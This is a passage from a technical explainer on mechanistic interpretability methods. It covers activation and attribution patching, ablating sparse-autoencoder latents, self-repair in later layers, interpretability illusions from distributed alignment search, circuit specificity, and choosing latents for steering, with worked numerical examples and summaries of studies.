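2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
3. Measure the change in the difference between the logits for "Rome" and "Paris".
4. Repeat for every component of interest.

Suppose the difference is 4 on the Colosseum prompt and −4 on the Louvre prompt. If patching one feed-forward block lowers it from 4 to 1, the patch has moved the output three eighths of the way from the Colosseum result to the Louvre result.

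The choice of prompts limits what the test can find. Both prompts are English sentences about the location of a landmark. A component that only detects English would have the same activation on both, so patching it would change nothing, even if the model couldn't answer without it. To find that component, one could patch from the Italian sentence "Il Colosseo è dentro". If patching a component has no effect, this shows only that the component doesn't carry the difference between the two English prompts to the output.

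Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer logit differences to probabilities as the output measure. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But a logit difference can also mislead when the model initially gives a high probability to the wrong answer, because a patch that only damages the model may lower that answer's logit, which looks like an improvement. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the logits of the right and wrong answers separately.

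### Necessary or sufficient?

One can patch in either direction. Noising copies an activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run and tests whether the original activation is necessary for the answer "Rome". Denoising copies an activation from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run and tests whether that activation is sufficient to produce "Rome".

The two tests can disagree. Suppose a later unit promotes the right answer and reads two features, A and B:

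| | The unit needs both A and B | The unit needs either A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Noising A alone | Answer lost | No change |
| Denoising A alone | No change | Answer restored |

Denoising alone would miss both features in the first case, and noising alone would miss both in the second. Real models contain backups like those in the second case, which is one reason removing a single feature can understate its importance.

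A component can also be sufficient to restore a prediction that normally depends on other components too. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's activation alone brings back "Prize", because the saved activation already reflects the head's copying. Noising, by contrast, shows that the head, the neuron and both words are necessary. Path patching can show which connections matter, because it lets a patch affect only one chosen later component while the others receive the original value.

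The ski-resort experiments used zero ablation to test both necessity and sufficiency. Removing the top 20 units showed that the network needed them as a group, and removing all the other units in the layer showed that those 20 were nearly sufficient for the ski-resort class.

For some models, suitable pairs of inputs already exist. *reward-lens* (2026) is a software library for analysing reward models, which score language models' answers. It uses the preferred and rejected answers from the training data as the two inputs, and lists zero ablation for cases without such a pair. But two answers to the same question can differ in many ways, so this test is less specific than the one with the Colosseum and the Louvre.

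### Estimating patches from the gradient

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component on every prompt. Attribution patching, the gradient estimate from the previous section, needs only one backward pass for all of them. If M is the output measure, a the current activation and δ the change that the patch would make, then

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M · δ

The estimate ignores any curvature between the two activations. For example, suppose the output is M(a) = 4a − a² and the patch moves a from 1 to 2. The slope at a = 1 is 2, so the estimated effect is 2 × (2 − 1) = 2. The output rises from 3 to 4, so the true effect is 1.

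Such errors occur in practice. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and measured effects for connections between components. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects and, judging by the best-fitting line, were about twice as large as they should have been. *AtP* (2024) describes two ways the method can miss a component entirely. The gradient through an attention head can be close to zero when nearly all the attention is on one position, and large positive and negative effects can cancel out.

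Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct the estimate with the next term of the Taylor series:

½ δᵀHδ

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. In the example, the second derivative is −2, so the correction is −1 and the corrected estimate is exactly 1. One can compute the correction without building the whole matrix, using about three times as much compute as a single backward pass. The size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate gives a reliability score. In the example the score is 0.5, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate.

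Zhang and Wang also found that the error comes mostly from the layers after the patched component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Even the corrected estimate can overshoot when a patch is large, so they also split patches into smaller steps. Using five steps reduced the error on Llama-3.1-8B by up to 82%. But the correction relies on smooth layers. In a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, the second derivatives of the logits are zero almost everywhere, so the correction would miss errors caused by units switching on or off.

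Another remedy is to measure a few effects exactly. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, observed that on a given prompt, many components' errors have the same sign. They patch a small sample of components, take the median error, and shift the estimates for all unmeasured components by that amount. They use their remaining measurements to patch the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this gave errors 17% to 26% lower than using every measurement on the components with the largest estimates, in the same running time.

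That is a useful but modest gain, and a conclusion that depends on a few particular features should still be checked with real patches. Patching only the components with the largest estimated effects also misses any whose effects the gradient wrongly estimates as near zero. *AtP* suggests patching random groups of the remaining components to see how much the estimates could have missed.

### Changing one latent and nothing else

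SAE latents need an extra precaution, because the SAE's output leaves out the reconstruction error e. Multiplying a latent's activation z by γ and passing the decoded vector to the later layers would make two changes at once, altering the latent and dropping e. Adding e back leaves only the intended change to the layer's activation vector h, along the latent's decoder direction d:

h′ = h + (γ − 1) z d

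Setting γ = 0 removes the latent, and setting γ = 1 leaves the model's behavior exactly as before, which is a convenient check on the code. Scaling can't switch on a latent whose activation is zero, so to give it the value t, one adds (t − z) d instead.

Some studies leave the error e out of both runs and compare the edited reconstruction with the unedited one. This also isolates the latent, but it tests a slightly different model from the original. Keeping e also has a drawback, because the error may contain part of the same concept, which remains after the latent is removed.

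Stevens and colleagues used the error-preserving edit on vision transformers. When they suppressed a latent for blue feathers in a picture of a blue jay, the predicted class changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. In another picture, they suppressed a latent for sand at every position. A classifier that labels each patch then changed its labels for the sandy patches to "earth, ground" and "water", while the labels for other patches stayed much the same. Both changes fit the names of the latents, but single pictures don't show how often such edits work.

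One can also vary the strength of a change instead of removing a feature. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) rescales a classifier's final weights, with the largest changes to the neurons that a latent's decoder direction affects most. Suppressing a latent for towers reduced accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, even though pictures of both activated it. Flovik attributes this difference to churches having other recognisable features, such as stained glass. Rescaling the weights is less precise than changing the latent itself, because it also weakens any other feature that uses the same neurons.

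### Masking groups of latents in CLIP

Lim and colleagues tested groups of latents from the CLIP SAE described earlier. CLIP can classify a photograph without further training by comparing the photograph's vector with the vectors for the class names. It correctly labelled 68.25% of photographs across ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, using all the latents, reduced accuracy to 64.82%. Setting every latent to zero reduced it to 0.1%, the same as guessing.

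Dropping the reconstruction error accounts for the 3.43-point difference between the first two figures. A footnote in the paper mentions adding the error back, but the 64.82% can't include that step, because the model would then have reproduced its original accuracy exactly. The 0.1% shows that the reconstruction carries the information needed for classification, but it doesn't show which latents matter.

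Lim and colleagues counted how often each latent was active on training images of each class. They removed the most frequently active latents for each class. As controls, they removed the same number of latents, either chosen at random or often active across all the classes. Removing a class's own top latents sharply reduced accuracy, and removing more of them reduced it further. Both controls had little effect until many latents were removed.

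The random control is weak, since most randomly chosen latents would be inactive anyway. The latents that were active across all classes make a better comparison, because removing them did change the activations. Their small effect fits the zebra example, in which the grass feature is highly active but the model can choose between the animals without it.

The researchers also ran the opposite test, keeping only the top latents for a class, and accuracy rose with the number kept. This is weaker evidence of sufficiency than it seems, because they chose the latents by the photograph's class, so the mask itself biases the prediction toward the right answer.

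### Eight latents in an aircraft classifier

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) compares removing part of the picture with removing a latent. The model is ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network that Sharma fine-tuned to recognise 70 aircraft families, with 92.2% accuracy on test images. Its last feature layer has a 7-by-7 grid of cells, and the sparse autoencoder describes each cell with 8,192 latents.

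Sharma selected eight latents that seemed interpretable, with patterns such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. For each latent, the experiment used the 50 test-set patches on which it was most active, and made these changes:

- Blur the patch where the latent is most active, or the 3 by 3 block of patches around it.
- Blur a random patch or block elsewhere in the same picture, as a control.
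- Set the latent to zero, either at that one patch or everywhere in the picture.
- Set a random latent to zero in the same places, as a control.

Sharma measured the effect of the last two kinds of change relative to the SAE's unedited reconstruction. The table shows averages over the eight latents.

| Change | Fall in the true class's logit | Fall in the margin | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
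| Blur 3 by 3 block around the peak | 4.503 | 4.909 | 22.0% |
| Blur random 3 by 3 block | 1.074 | 1.106 | 4.5% |
| Blur peak patch only | 0.478 | 0.623 | 1.5% |
| Blur random patch | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.5% |
| Zero the latent everywhere | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0% |
| Zero a random latent everywhere | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0% |
| Zero the latent at its peak | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0% |
| Zero a random latent at the peak | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0% |

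Blurring the block around a latent's peak affected the logit about four times as much as blurring a random block, so these latents tend to peak in places that the classifier relies on. Removing the latents across the whole image had only about 2% of the effect of blurring around their peaks, and changed no predictions.

Blurring a block is a much larger change than zeroing a latent. A blurred block covers up to 9 of the 49 patches and affects every latent that responds to anything there, while zeroing removes only one of 8,192 latents. Zeroing a latent at a single patch also has a small effect because the classifier averages all 49 cells before its final layers, which dilutes a change to one cell. Zeroing a latent everywhere had 14 times the effect of zeroing it at its peak, which suggests that it was active in other cells too.

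The results for individual latents show that blurring a region reveals little about the latent that peaks there. Latent 1420 responds mostly to flap track fairings, the pods under an aircraft's wings. Blurring the block around its peak had the largest effect of all eight latents, lowering the logit by 5.846 and changing 54% of the predictions, but zeroing the latent everywhere had the smallest effect, lowering the logit by only 0.012. The blurred region clearly mattered, but the classifier must have used most of its content through other features.

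Another latent, which responds to cabin windows on airliners, had the highest average activation of the eight. Zeroing it everywhere lowered the true class's logit by 0.074, but the margin fell by only 0.016 because the logit of the highest-scoring other class fell as well. This makes sense because many kinds of airliner share this window pattern. The latent with the largest effect responded to the area around the wings and engines of the Boeing 747. Removing it lowered the true class's logit by 0.237 and the margin by 0.352.

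The controls could have been stricter. A random latent is probably inactive, and setting an inactive latent to zero does nothing, so an effect close to zero was almost guaranteed. A random active latent, like those Gu and colleagues used, would have been better. A random block may contain mostly sky, so some of the difference between the blurring results may only show that the classifier relies on the aircraft's pixels.

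The study also covers only one model, one dataset and one SAE. Sharma chose the eight latents by hand and tested them only where they were most active, so we can't infer how many of the other 8,184 latents matter. Each of the eight had a small effect on the true class's logit, and none decided a prediction alone. Sharma attributes this to the evidence being spread over many latents and positions. Removing groups of related latents, which Sharma proposes for future work, would test this explanation directly.

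## When does removing a feature give the wrong answer?

Suppose a model outputs max(a, b), the larger of two feature activations, and both activations are 5. Setting either feature to zero leaves the output at 5, but setting both to zero lowers it to 0. Testing the features one at a time would therefore give a false negative for each, since the output appears to depend on neither. Each feature has a Shapley value of 2.5, the average of what it adds to the output when it is added first (5) and when it is added second (0).

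The two activations don't have to be equal for this to happen:

| | a = 5, b = 5 | a = 5, b = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall after removing a | 0 | 1 |
| Fall after removing b | 0 | 0 |
| Fall after removing both | 5 | 5 |
| Shapley values | 2.5, 2.5 | 3, 2 |

Removing features in groups reveals the dependence, but there are too many groups to try them all. If 300 features are active on a token, they form 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million triples. Researchers therefore have to guess which features could stand in for each other, such as those that respond to similar inputs, and they will miss any backup they don't guess. Removing a group also disturbs the layer more than removing one feature, so the control has to remove a group of the same size.

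### When later layers make up for the loss

In the max example, the backup is the same before and after the removal, but in language models, later layers can also change their output when an earlier component is missing. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, named this after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They tested a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

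They measured each layer's importance for the logit of the model's top answer in two ways. The direct effect is the change in the logit when they replace the layer's output and keep every later layer's output fixed. The total effect is the change when the later layers also recompute, as in an ordinary ablation. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer should also harm the later layers that rely on it.

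Two changes in later layers explain the difference. After the researchers removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often added more to the top answer's logit. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower that logit, also lowered it less. Suppose the removed layer had added 2 to the logit. If the later attention layer now adds 0.7 more and a feed-forward layer subtracts 0.7 less, the logit falls by only 0.6. For middle layers, the two changes together offset about 70% of the loss.

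Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed one attention head at a time on ordinary text from the models' training data. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. On some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

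Part of this self-repair comes from simple arithmetic in the final normalisation layer, which divides the residual stream by a scale S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream. The new scale S′ is then smaller, and dividing by it enlarges everything that remains:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

With a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, the logit changes by 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% difference in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. On the tokens where each head mattered most, normalisation offset roughly 30% of the direct effect on average across many layers, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough guide.

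Two remedies are to measure direct effects and to hold the normalisation scale fixed during the removal. But a direct effect leaves out everything a component does through later layers. In McGrath and colleagues' model, early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. A direct effect also includes contributions that later layers cancel. If a layer adds 2 to a logit and the next layer always subtracts the same 2, the direct effect is 2 even though the output doesn't depend on the first layer.

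Partial cancellation of this kind is common even without intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven families of open models, many layers partly reversed the previous layer's contribution. The cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions averaged about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer could add something similar to what was missing, although they caution that removal puts the model in a state it doesn't reach in normal use.

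The next layer may therefore cancel most of a feature. If this is why removing the feature changes nothing, the null result is correct and the feature's direct effect is misleading.

Rushing and Nanda think that self-repair is a limited problem when the goal is only to find the most important components. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out when self-repair reduces their measured effect. Components near the cutoff for importance are more likely to be misclassified. This evidence is about heads and whole layers, and McGrath and colleagues leave open whether later layers also compensate when individual features are removed.

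### One concept in several latents

SAEs can also cause false negatives, because a concept in the model may not correspond to a single latent. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones. For example, a latent for stripes may be replaced by one for stripes on an animal's flank and another for stripes on its legs. Both are active on a photograph of a whole zebra, so removing one leaves the other in place, and the prediction may barely change even if it depends on stripes.

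In feature absorption, a specific latent replaces a general one on some inputs. Suppose a model represents a zebra as 3s + 4z, where s and z are perpendicular unit vectors for stripes and zebras. An SAE could use one latent for each direction, with activations of 3 and 4 and a sparsity penalty of λ(3 + 4) = 7λ. But a single latent with the decoder direction (3s + 4z)/5 and an activation of 5 reconstructs the same vector with a penalty of only 5λ, so training favours it. The general stripes latent may still respond to striped shirts, but it stays at zero on zebras. Removing that latent when the model processes a zebra photograph therefore changes nothing, even if the model's answer depends on s.

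The remedy is to remove every latent whose decoder direction has a large component along s, or to subtract the s component from the layer's activation vector. Both methods need an independent estimate of s, for example from labelled pictures. Removing the combined latent also deletes 4z, so a fall in the zebra logit might be unrelated to stripes.

### States that no input produces

An intervention can also produce a false positive by changing the output through a computation that never happens on real inputs. Suppose a later unit computes ReLU(b − a) and subtracts the result from the zebra logit, and a is larger than b on every real photograph, so the unit is always off. If a is 5 and b is 4, setting a to zero turns the unit on and lowers the logit by 4. Although one could say that a was keeping the unit off, the unit never causes any difference between the model's predictions on two real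 photographs.

Rushing and Nanda measured how the replacement value affects the normalisation scale. They replaced the output of one attention head in Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens where the head had mattered most. The scale shrank on 91% of those tokens when the replacement was the head's output on other text, on 99% when it was the head's average output, and on all of them when it was zeros. For another head in the same layer, inserting zeros sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.

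The recommended options are avoiding zeros, freezing the normalisation scale, or patching only selected paths. Even if the replacement value comes from another input, it may combine with the other features in a way that no input produces. Repeating the test with several replacement values helps show whether the result depends on the choice of value, but it takes more runs.

### Patching along a dormant direction

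Researchers also use interventions to search for features. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction v so that copying the activation along v from one input to another changes the output in the intended way. With activation vectors x_A and x_B, and v of length 1, the patched vector is

x_B + (v · x_A − v · x_B) v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that this can succeed with a direction that the model doesn't use. Take the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and a layer with two coordinates. The first coordinate is 3 for Paris and −3 for Rome, but it is disconnected, meaning that it has no influence on later layers. The second is dormant. It is 0 on both prompts, but a positive value would push the output towards "Paris". The vectors are therefore (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and patching from the first prompt into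 the second gives these results:

| Part copied into the Colosseum run | Patched vector | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (3, 0) | None |
| Second coordinate | (−3, 0) | None |
| Whole vector | (3, 0) | None |
| Direction v = (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 3) | Towards "Paris" |

The activation along v differs between the prompts only because the first coordinate differs. But v points equally along both coordinates, so the patch adds 3 to each, and the second coordinate takes a value it doesn't have on either prompt.

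Makelov and colleagues argue that such directions are likely to exist in many feed-forward blocks, because the matrix that follows a block's hidden layer maps many directions to zero. In a task where the model has to choose between two names, they used DAS to find a direction that seemed to encode the names' positions. This direction was in a feed-forward layer that, according to earlier work, contributed almost nothing to the task. DAS also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, and further experiments supported that one. DAS can therefore find directions that the model uses, but a successful patch alone doesn't show that the model uses the direction.

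The example suggests two checks. One is to patch the whole vector and see whether the effect persists. The other is to patch along only the part of v that influences later layers. In the example, that part is the dormant coordinate, and the effect disappears.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under the technical definition. The test could therefore reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves consider sound. Wu and colleagues also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

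The disagreement is partly about how to describe the same facts. In the example, patching along (1, −1)/√2 gives (0, −3), which would push the output away from "Paris". One could say that the layer contains two directions that both carry the city and cancel each other. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is equivalent, but they find it implausible that nearly every feed-forward layer between two communicating components would contain such a pair.

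More recent work partly supports both sides. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to first order, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a vector add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, patching a DAS direction in the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did.

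The usual training objective rewards DAS for making the new answer as likely as possible. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained it to match the effect that the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared. This supports Wu and colleagues' claim that training matters a great deal. It also supports the original warning, since the usual objective favours directions with inflated effects. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret a direction whose effect vanishes when one patches the whole vector. The effect may be an artefact of the method, or the direction may belong to a pair that the model computes and then cancels, and a larger effect is not evidence for either view.

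### A small set that preserves the prediction

Another approach is to look for the smallest set of neurons that preserves the prediction and treat it as the set the model used. In the max example, however, keeping either a or b alone preserves the output of 5, so the test gives no basis for choosing between them.

The neurons that preserve a prediction when the rest are removed can be largely ones that were inactive in the original run, as Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) showed in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*. Removing one neuron can activate another, which can then help to preserve the prediction. For example, removing a can activate a neuron that computes ReLU(b − a). To demonstrate this, they built an algorithm that repeatedly removes the least important neuron, chosen only from the active neurons and judged by activation times gradient.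 They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images. When 10% of the neurons were left, about 69% of these had originally been inactive.

That figure comes from an algorithm designed to fail, so it shows how wrong a selection can be while still preserving the prediction. Distillation-guided routing, an earlier method that learns a gate for each neuron, was meant to find the neurons that matter. When all its gates started at 1, about 8% of the neurons it selected had originally been inactive. When the gates started at random values, its selections differed more from the originally active neurons.

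Khakzar and colleagues propose selecting neurons by their contributions instead, using activation times gradient or integrated gradients. Both rules give an inactive neuron a score of zero, so they avoid this failure by definition, but that doesn't show that they select the right neurons. As further evidence, Khakzar and colleagues generated images that maximised the output of the reduced network. For a photograph of figs, the contribution-based selections produced recognisable figs, while most of the selections based on preserving the prediction produced something like noise.

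### Do circuits recur, and do they belong to one task?

A circuit is a small set of connected units that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour, such as adding two numbers. The usual evidence is that removing the circuit harms the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, also tested whether the same units recur across examples of a task, and whether a circuit matters more for its own task than for others. They used five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the choice between two names, questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. For each model and task, they proceeded as follows:

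1. Score every unit on each of 1,000 prompts with a fast estimate of its patching effect, and keep the top 10% for each prompt.
2. Define the task's circuit as the units that appear in at least half of these sets. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's set that belongs to the task's circuit.
3. Set the circuit to zero and measure accuracy on 200 other prompts.
4. As a control, remove a random set from outside the circuit, with the same number and types of units. Necessity is the extra loss of accuracy from removing the circuit, divided by the original accuracy.
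5. Remove each of the other five tasks' circuits. The specificity gap is the loss from removing the task's own circuit minus the average loss from removing the others.

They did this both for whole components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks) and for single neurons in the feed-forward blocks. For scoring, they used both EAP-IG, which averages gradients between two inputs, and RelP, which uses rules from layer-wise relevance propagation.

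| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Specificity gap with mean ablation | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

Component circuits found with EAP-IG easily pass the usual test, but removing another task's circuit does almost as much damage. The circuits overlap heavily. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them feed-forward blocks. The random control can't reveal this because it removes only components outside the circuit, which leaves the shared ones in place. Neuron circuits are much more specific to their tasks, but they contain only a small part of what the method finds on any one prompt.

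Using averages instead of zeros hardly changed these conclusions, but changing the scoring method changed the circuits a lot. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. For the same task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP overlapped by only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The two methods' component scores were also weakly correlated. Some of the low reuse among neurons may therefore come from noise in the scores rather than from differences in what the model does.

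Li and Subramani repeated the experiments with SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B, keeping the reconstruction error in place. Mean reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons and more than 90% for components on every task. The specificity gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy, close to the 29.7% for neurons. Latent circuits averaged 226 latents, about a tenth of the 2,242 neurons in the average neuron circuit. With a dictionary four times as large, where more splitting would be expected, reuse was unchanged on two of the three tasks they checked and slightly lower on the third.

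The task of choosing between two names gives an example of a false negative. Removing the 256 latents in the task's circuit left accuracy at 100%. But removing each prompt's own top 10% of latents lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which makes the name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. The second test removed roughly 1,000 to 3,000 latents at once, so some of the drop may reflect general damage to the model. Even so, the null result for the shared latents doesn't mean that the model performs the task without using latents.

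### What null and positive results license

When removing a feature doesn't change the output, the result applies only to the inputs and replacement value tested, and the rest of the network may have compensated for the removal. The claim that the model doesn't use the feature becomes more credible if removing it together with the features most likely to compensate for it also changes nothing. Without such a test, the aircraft latents in the previous section, none of which changed a prediction when removed individually, could be either unimportant or compensated for by other features.

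A positive result shows only that this particular edit can change the output. To conclude that the model uses the feature on ordinary inputs, researchers also need to replace the feature's value with one it takes on similar inputs. If the feature is a learned direction, patching the whole vector should also change the output, unless separate evidence shows that the rest of the vector cancels the direction's effect. To claim that a feature serves one task in particular, researchers also need to check that removing features that matter for other tasks harms performance on this task less.

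## Why can a strongly active feature have little effect on the output?

Backups can hide the effect of a feature that the model uses, but a strongly active feature may also have little effect when it has no backup. Sometimes the output doesn't depend on the feature. In other cases, the feature affects something that the experiment didn't measure. Either could contribute to weak correlations such as the 0.111 that Achtibat and colleagues found between activation and relevance within one channel.

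### Effects that never reach the output

In the simplest case, later layers don't use the feature's direction. If a feature has activation a and direction d, a later unit with weights w receives a · (w · d) from it. When w and d are perpendicular, this is zero however large a is. In a transformer, the feature still has a slight effect through normalisation. Adding a vector of length 10 perpendicular to a residual stream vector of length 100 increases the total length to about 100.5, so normalisation shrinks the stream's other components by about 0.5%.

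A feature may also raise the logits of competing classes equally, as hooves did for "zebra" and "horse", which leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. Similarly, a feature that adds 2 to the attention score of every position doesn't change the attention weights, because the softmax inside an attention head depends only on the differences between scores.

When two features cancel each other's effect on the output, removing only one of them can still change the output. Suppose a feature for stripes adds 5 to a logit and a feature for painted wood subtracts 5. Together they contribute nothing, but removing the stripes feature alone lowers the logit by 5 if the painted wood feature still subtracts 5. Removal has no effect only if the painted wood feature always subtracts whatever the stripes feature adds, which one can check by rerunning the later layers without the stripes feature.

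Finally, the output may be saturated. Removing stripes lowered the probability of "zebra" to 50% because the margin was only 3. If the margin had been 12, losing the same 3 would have lowered the probability only from 99.9994% to 99.988%. Measuring the change in the margin instead of the probability solves this, but it doesn't help when several features push a hidden unit past its cap, because those features are redundant.

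### Effects on other outputs and later tokens

A feature may affect an output that nobody measured, like the button filter that matters for "typewriter keyboard" but not for "remote control". In a language model, that output may also come later in the text. For example, in the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak Turkish", a feature for the country could be active at "Turkey", where the next token is a comma. Removing the feature might barely change the comma's probability. But after "speak", attention can use the vector at "Turkey", so the same removal might make "Turkish" much less likely. Recording only the prediction at "Turkey" would miss this effect.

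A feature can also affect the output by changing where an attention head attends, without directly promoting any words. Suppose a head gives two earlier positions equal scores, so each gets a weight of 0.5. A feature that raises one score by 3 changes the weights to 0.95 and 0.05, and the head then copies almost all its content from one position. An attribution graph that holds attention weights fixed would not attribute this change to the feature.

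*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* looks for such latents in the model's weights. For two latents i and j and one head in the next layer, it computes

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √D

Here qᵢ is the query that the head would compute from latent i's decoder direction, kⱼ is the key it would compute from latent j's, and D is the number of coordinates in these vectors. A softmax over all j then simulates how latent i would distribute attention among the other latents. A latent is a "query specialist" if its top ten targets receive more than 95% of its simulated attention in at least one head. It is a "key hub" if the ten latents that attend to it most give it more than 25% of their simulated attention on average.

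Real positions have many active latents, so the study tested these predictions by removing latents from Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models. It compared each specialist with another latent that was active at the same position and had a decoder direction of similar length. Removing a query specialist typically changed the relevant attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing its comparison latent, depending on the model and layer. For key hubs, the ratio was 9 to 37. Part of this gap may come from activation strength, because the study used the prompt on which the specialist was most active, while the comparison latent only had to be active there.

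The study also picked out latents whose decoder directions promote a coherent group of tokens, such as variants of "trust". Removing one changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other latents active at the same positions. In Gemma-2, latents without a coherent group of tokens tended to participate more in attention, although the two populations overlapped a lot. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, latents that detect particular input tokens could participate more than the rest. A latent that promotes no clear set of words may therefore still affect attention, though a latent can also do both.

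### Latents for the input and latents for the output

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) compare the tokens that activate a latent with the tokens it promotes. They first list the 20 tokens that the latent's decoder direction would promote if it went straight to the output. To find these tokens, they use the logit lens, applying the final normalisation to the direction and multiplying the result by the matrix that produces logits.

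The **input score** uses 20 to 100 texts on which the latent is strongly active. It is the share of these texts in which the token with the highest activation is on the list.

The **output score** uses the neutral prompt "In my experience,". They raise the latent's activation by ten times the highest activation of any latent on that prompt, then look at the best-ranked token from the list. With rank r, probability p and a vocabulary of V tokens, they compute

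P = (1 − r/V) · p

The score is P after the intervention minus P before it. For a token near the top of the ranking, the factor in brackets is close to 1, so the score is roughly the increase in the token's probability.

A latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B that was active on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. A latent for "hair" in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Raising the "hair" latent by a suitable amount led the model to write about a girl with messy hair.

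Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores were close to zero. The pattern was reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in between. Their plot shows that most latents scored near zero on at least one of the two measures and only a few scored high on both, but they don't give a percentage. One of those few was a latent for "contact". Increasing its activation made the model write "lenses", a word that often follows "contact".

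A latent with a low output score can still affect the output. When the researchers raised the "primary" latent very strongly, the model repeated "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". The latent clearly influenced later layers, but "school" wasn't one of the listed tokens. Early latents mostly act through many later layers, and the output score only detects those that still promote the listed tokens at the end.

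The output score is more useful for its intended purpose, choosing latents for steering. Steering means raising a latent to push the model's text towards a concept. A threshold of 0.01 excluded about 60% of the latents. With a threshold of 0.9, the average number of listed tokens in a short generated text rose from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. This test is partly circular, because it counts the same tokens as the score. AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is a more independent test. It rates texts from 0 to 2 for whether they express the concept, read fluently and follow the instructions.

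| Method on Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, published AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, a fine-tuning method | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the published results. The filter's improvement over their own rerun was smaller, by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. The filtered average also leaves out concepts whose latents failed the threshold, while the averages for the other methods include every concept. In the published results, choosing latents by how well their activations predicted the concept had not helped, with scores of 0.186 and 0.143.

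### Describing a latent by its effects

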